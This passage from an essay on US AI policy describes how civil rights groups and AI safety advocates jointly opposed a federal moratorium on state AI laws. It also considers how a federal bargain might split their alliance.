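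Two days later, Common Sense Media (2025) announced another letter, from 77 groups. Its leaders included Encode Justice, which had sponsored California's bill on catastrophic risk. One list of signatories held by the Senate commerce committee includes both Data & Society and the Future of Life Institute, along with conservationists and a newsletter for Christian parents. The signatories almost certainly did not all agree about superintelligence.

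The Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, wanted to save the Colorado AI Act, which deals with discrimination by automated systems, while safety advocates were trying to pass state laws on the largest models. The proposed federal ban on state AI laws would have stopped both, so each side could protect its own laws by helping to defend the other's. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 in July. When the White House was reportedly considering a similar measure, Demand Progress and its allies told President Trump that "there is no acceptable version of an AI moratorium". Later, more than 250 organisations opposed adding a ban to a defence spending bill, according to Demand Progress.

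This campaign comes close to meeting three conditions that ethics researchers often set: companies must answer for the harm they do, affected people must have a say, and demands must bind companies now. Demand Progress told the Senate that under the ban, a company could deliberately design a harmful algorithm and remain unaccountable to lawmakers and the public. The campaign also defended actual laws rather than principles for future machines.

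The opposition to the defence bill's ban involved affected people better than the Stanford workshop did. It included parents' groups and unions, among them SAG-AFTRA, which represents actors whose faces and voices companies can now copy. Union members can vote out leaders who sign a bad letter, but interviewees in an academic study can't remove the researchers. The Leadership Conference wanted a role beyond signing letters, and objected to overriding state laws when Congress had not adopted safeguards "in partnership with civil rights and civil society groups".

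None of these conditions depends on how likely extinction is, so a safety advocate who believes AI may kill everyone and an ethics researcher who finds that belief absurd can both accept all three. Their alliance is harder to sustain when someone else offers one side better terms.

Congress could propose strict federal tests for the most powerful models on condition that states give up their laws on biased hiring and lending. Safety advocates might then gain more than they had ever won in a state legislature, while civil rights groups would lose the Colorado law and get nothing in return. OpenAI's September 2026 call for mandatory national rules makes such a bargain easier to imagine. The organisations that told Trump no version of a moratorium was acceptable would have to reject the bargain or break their word.
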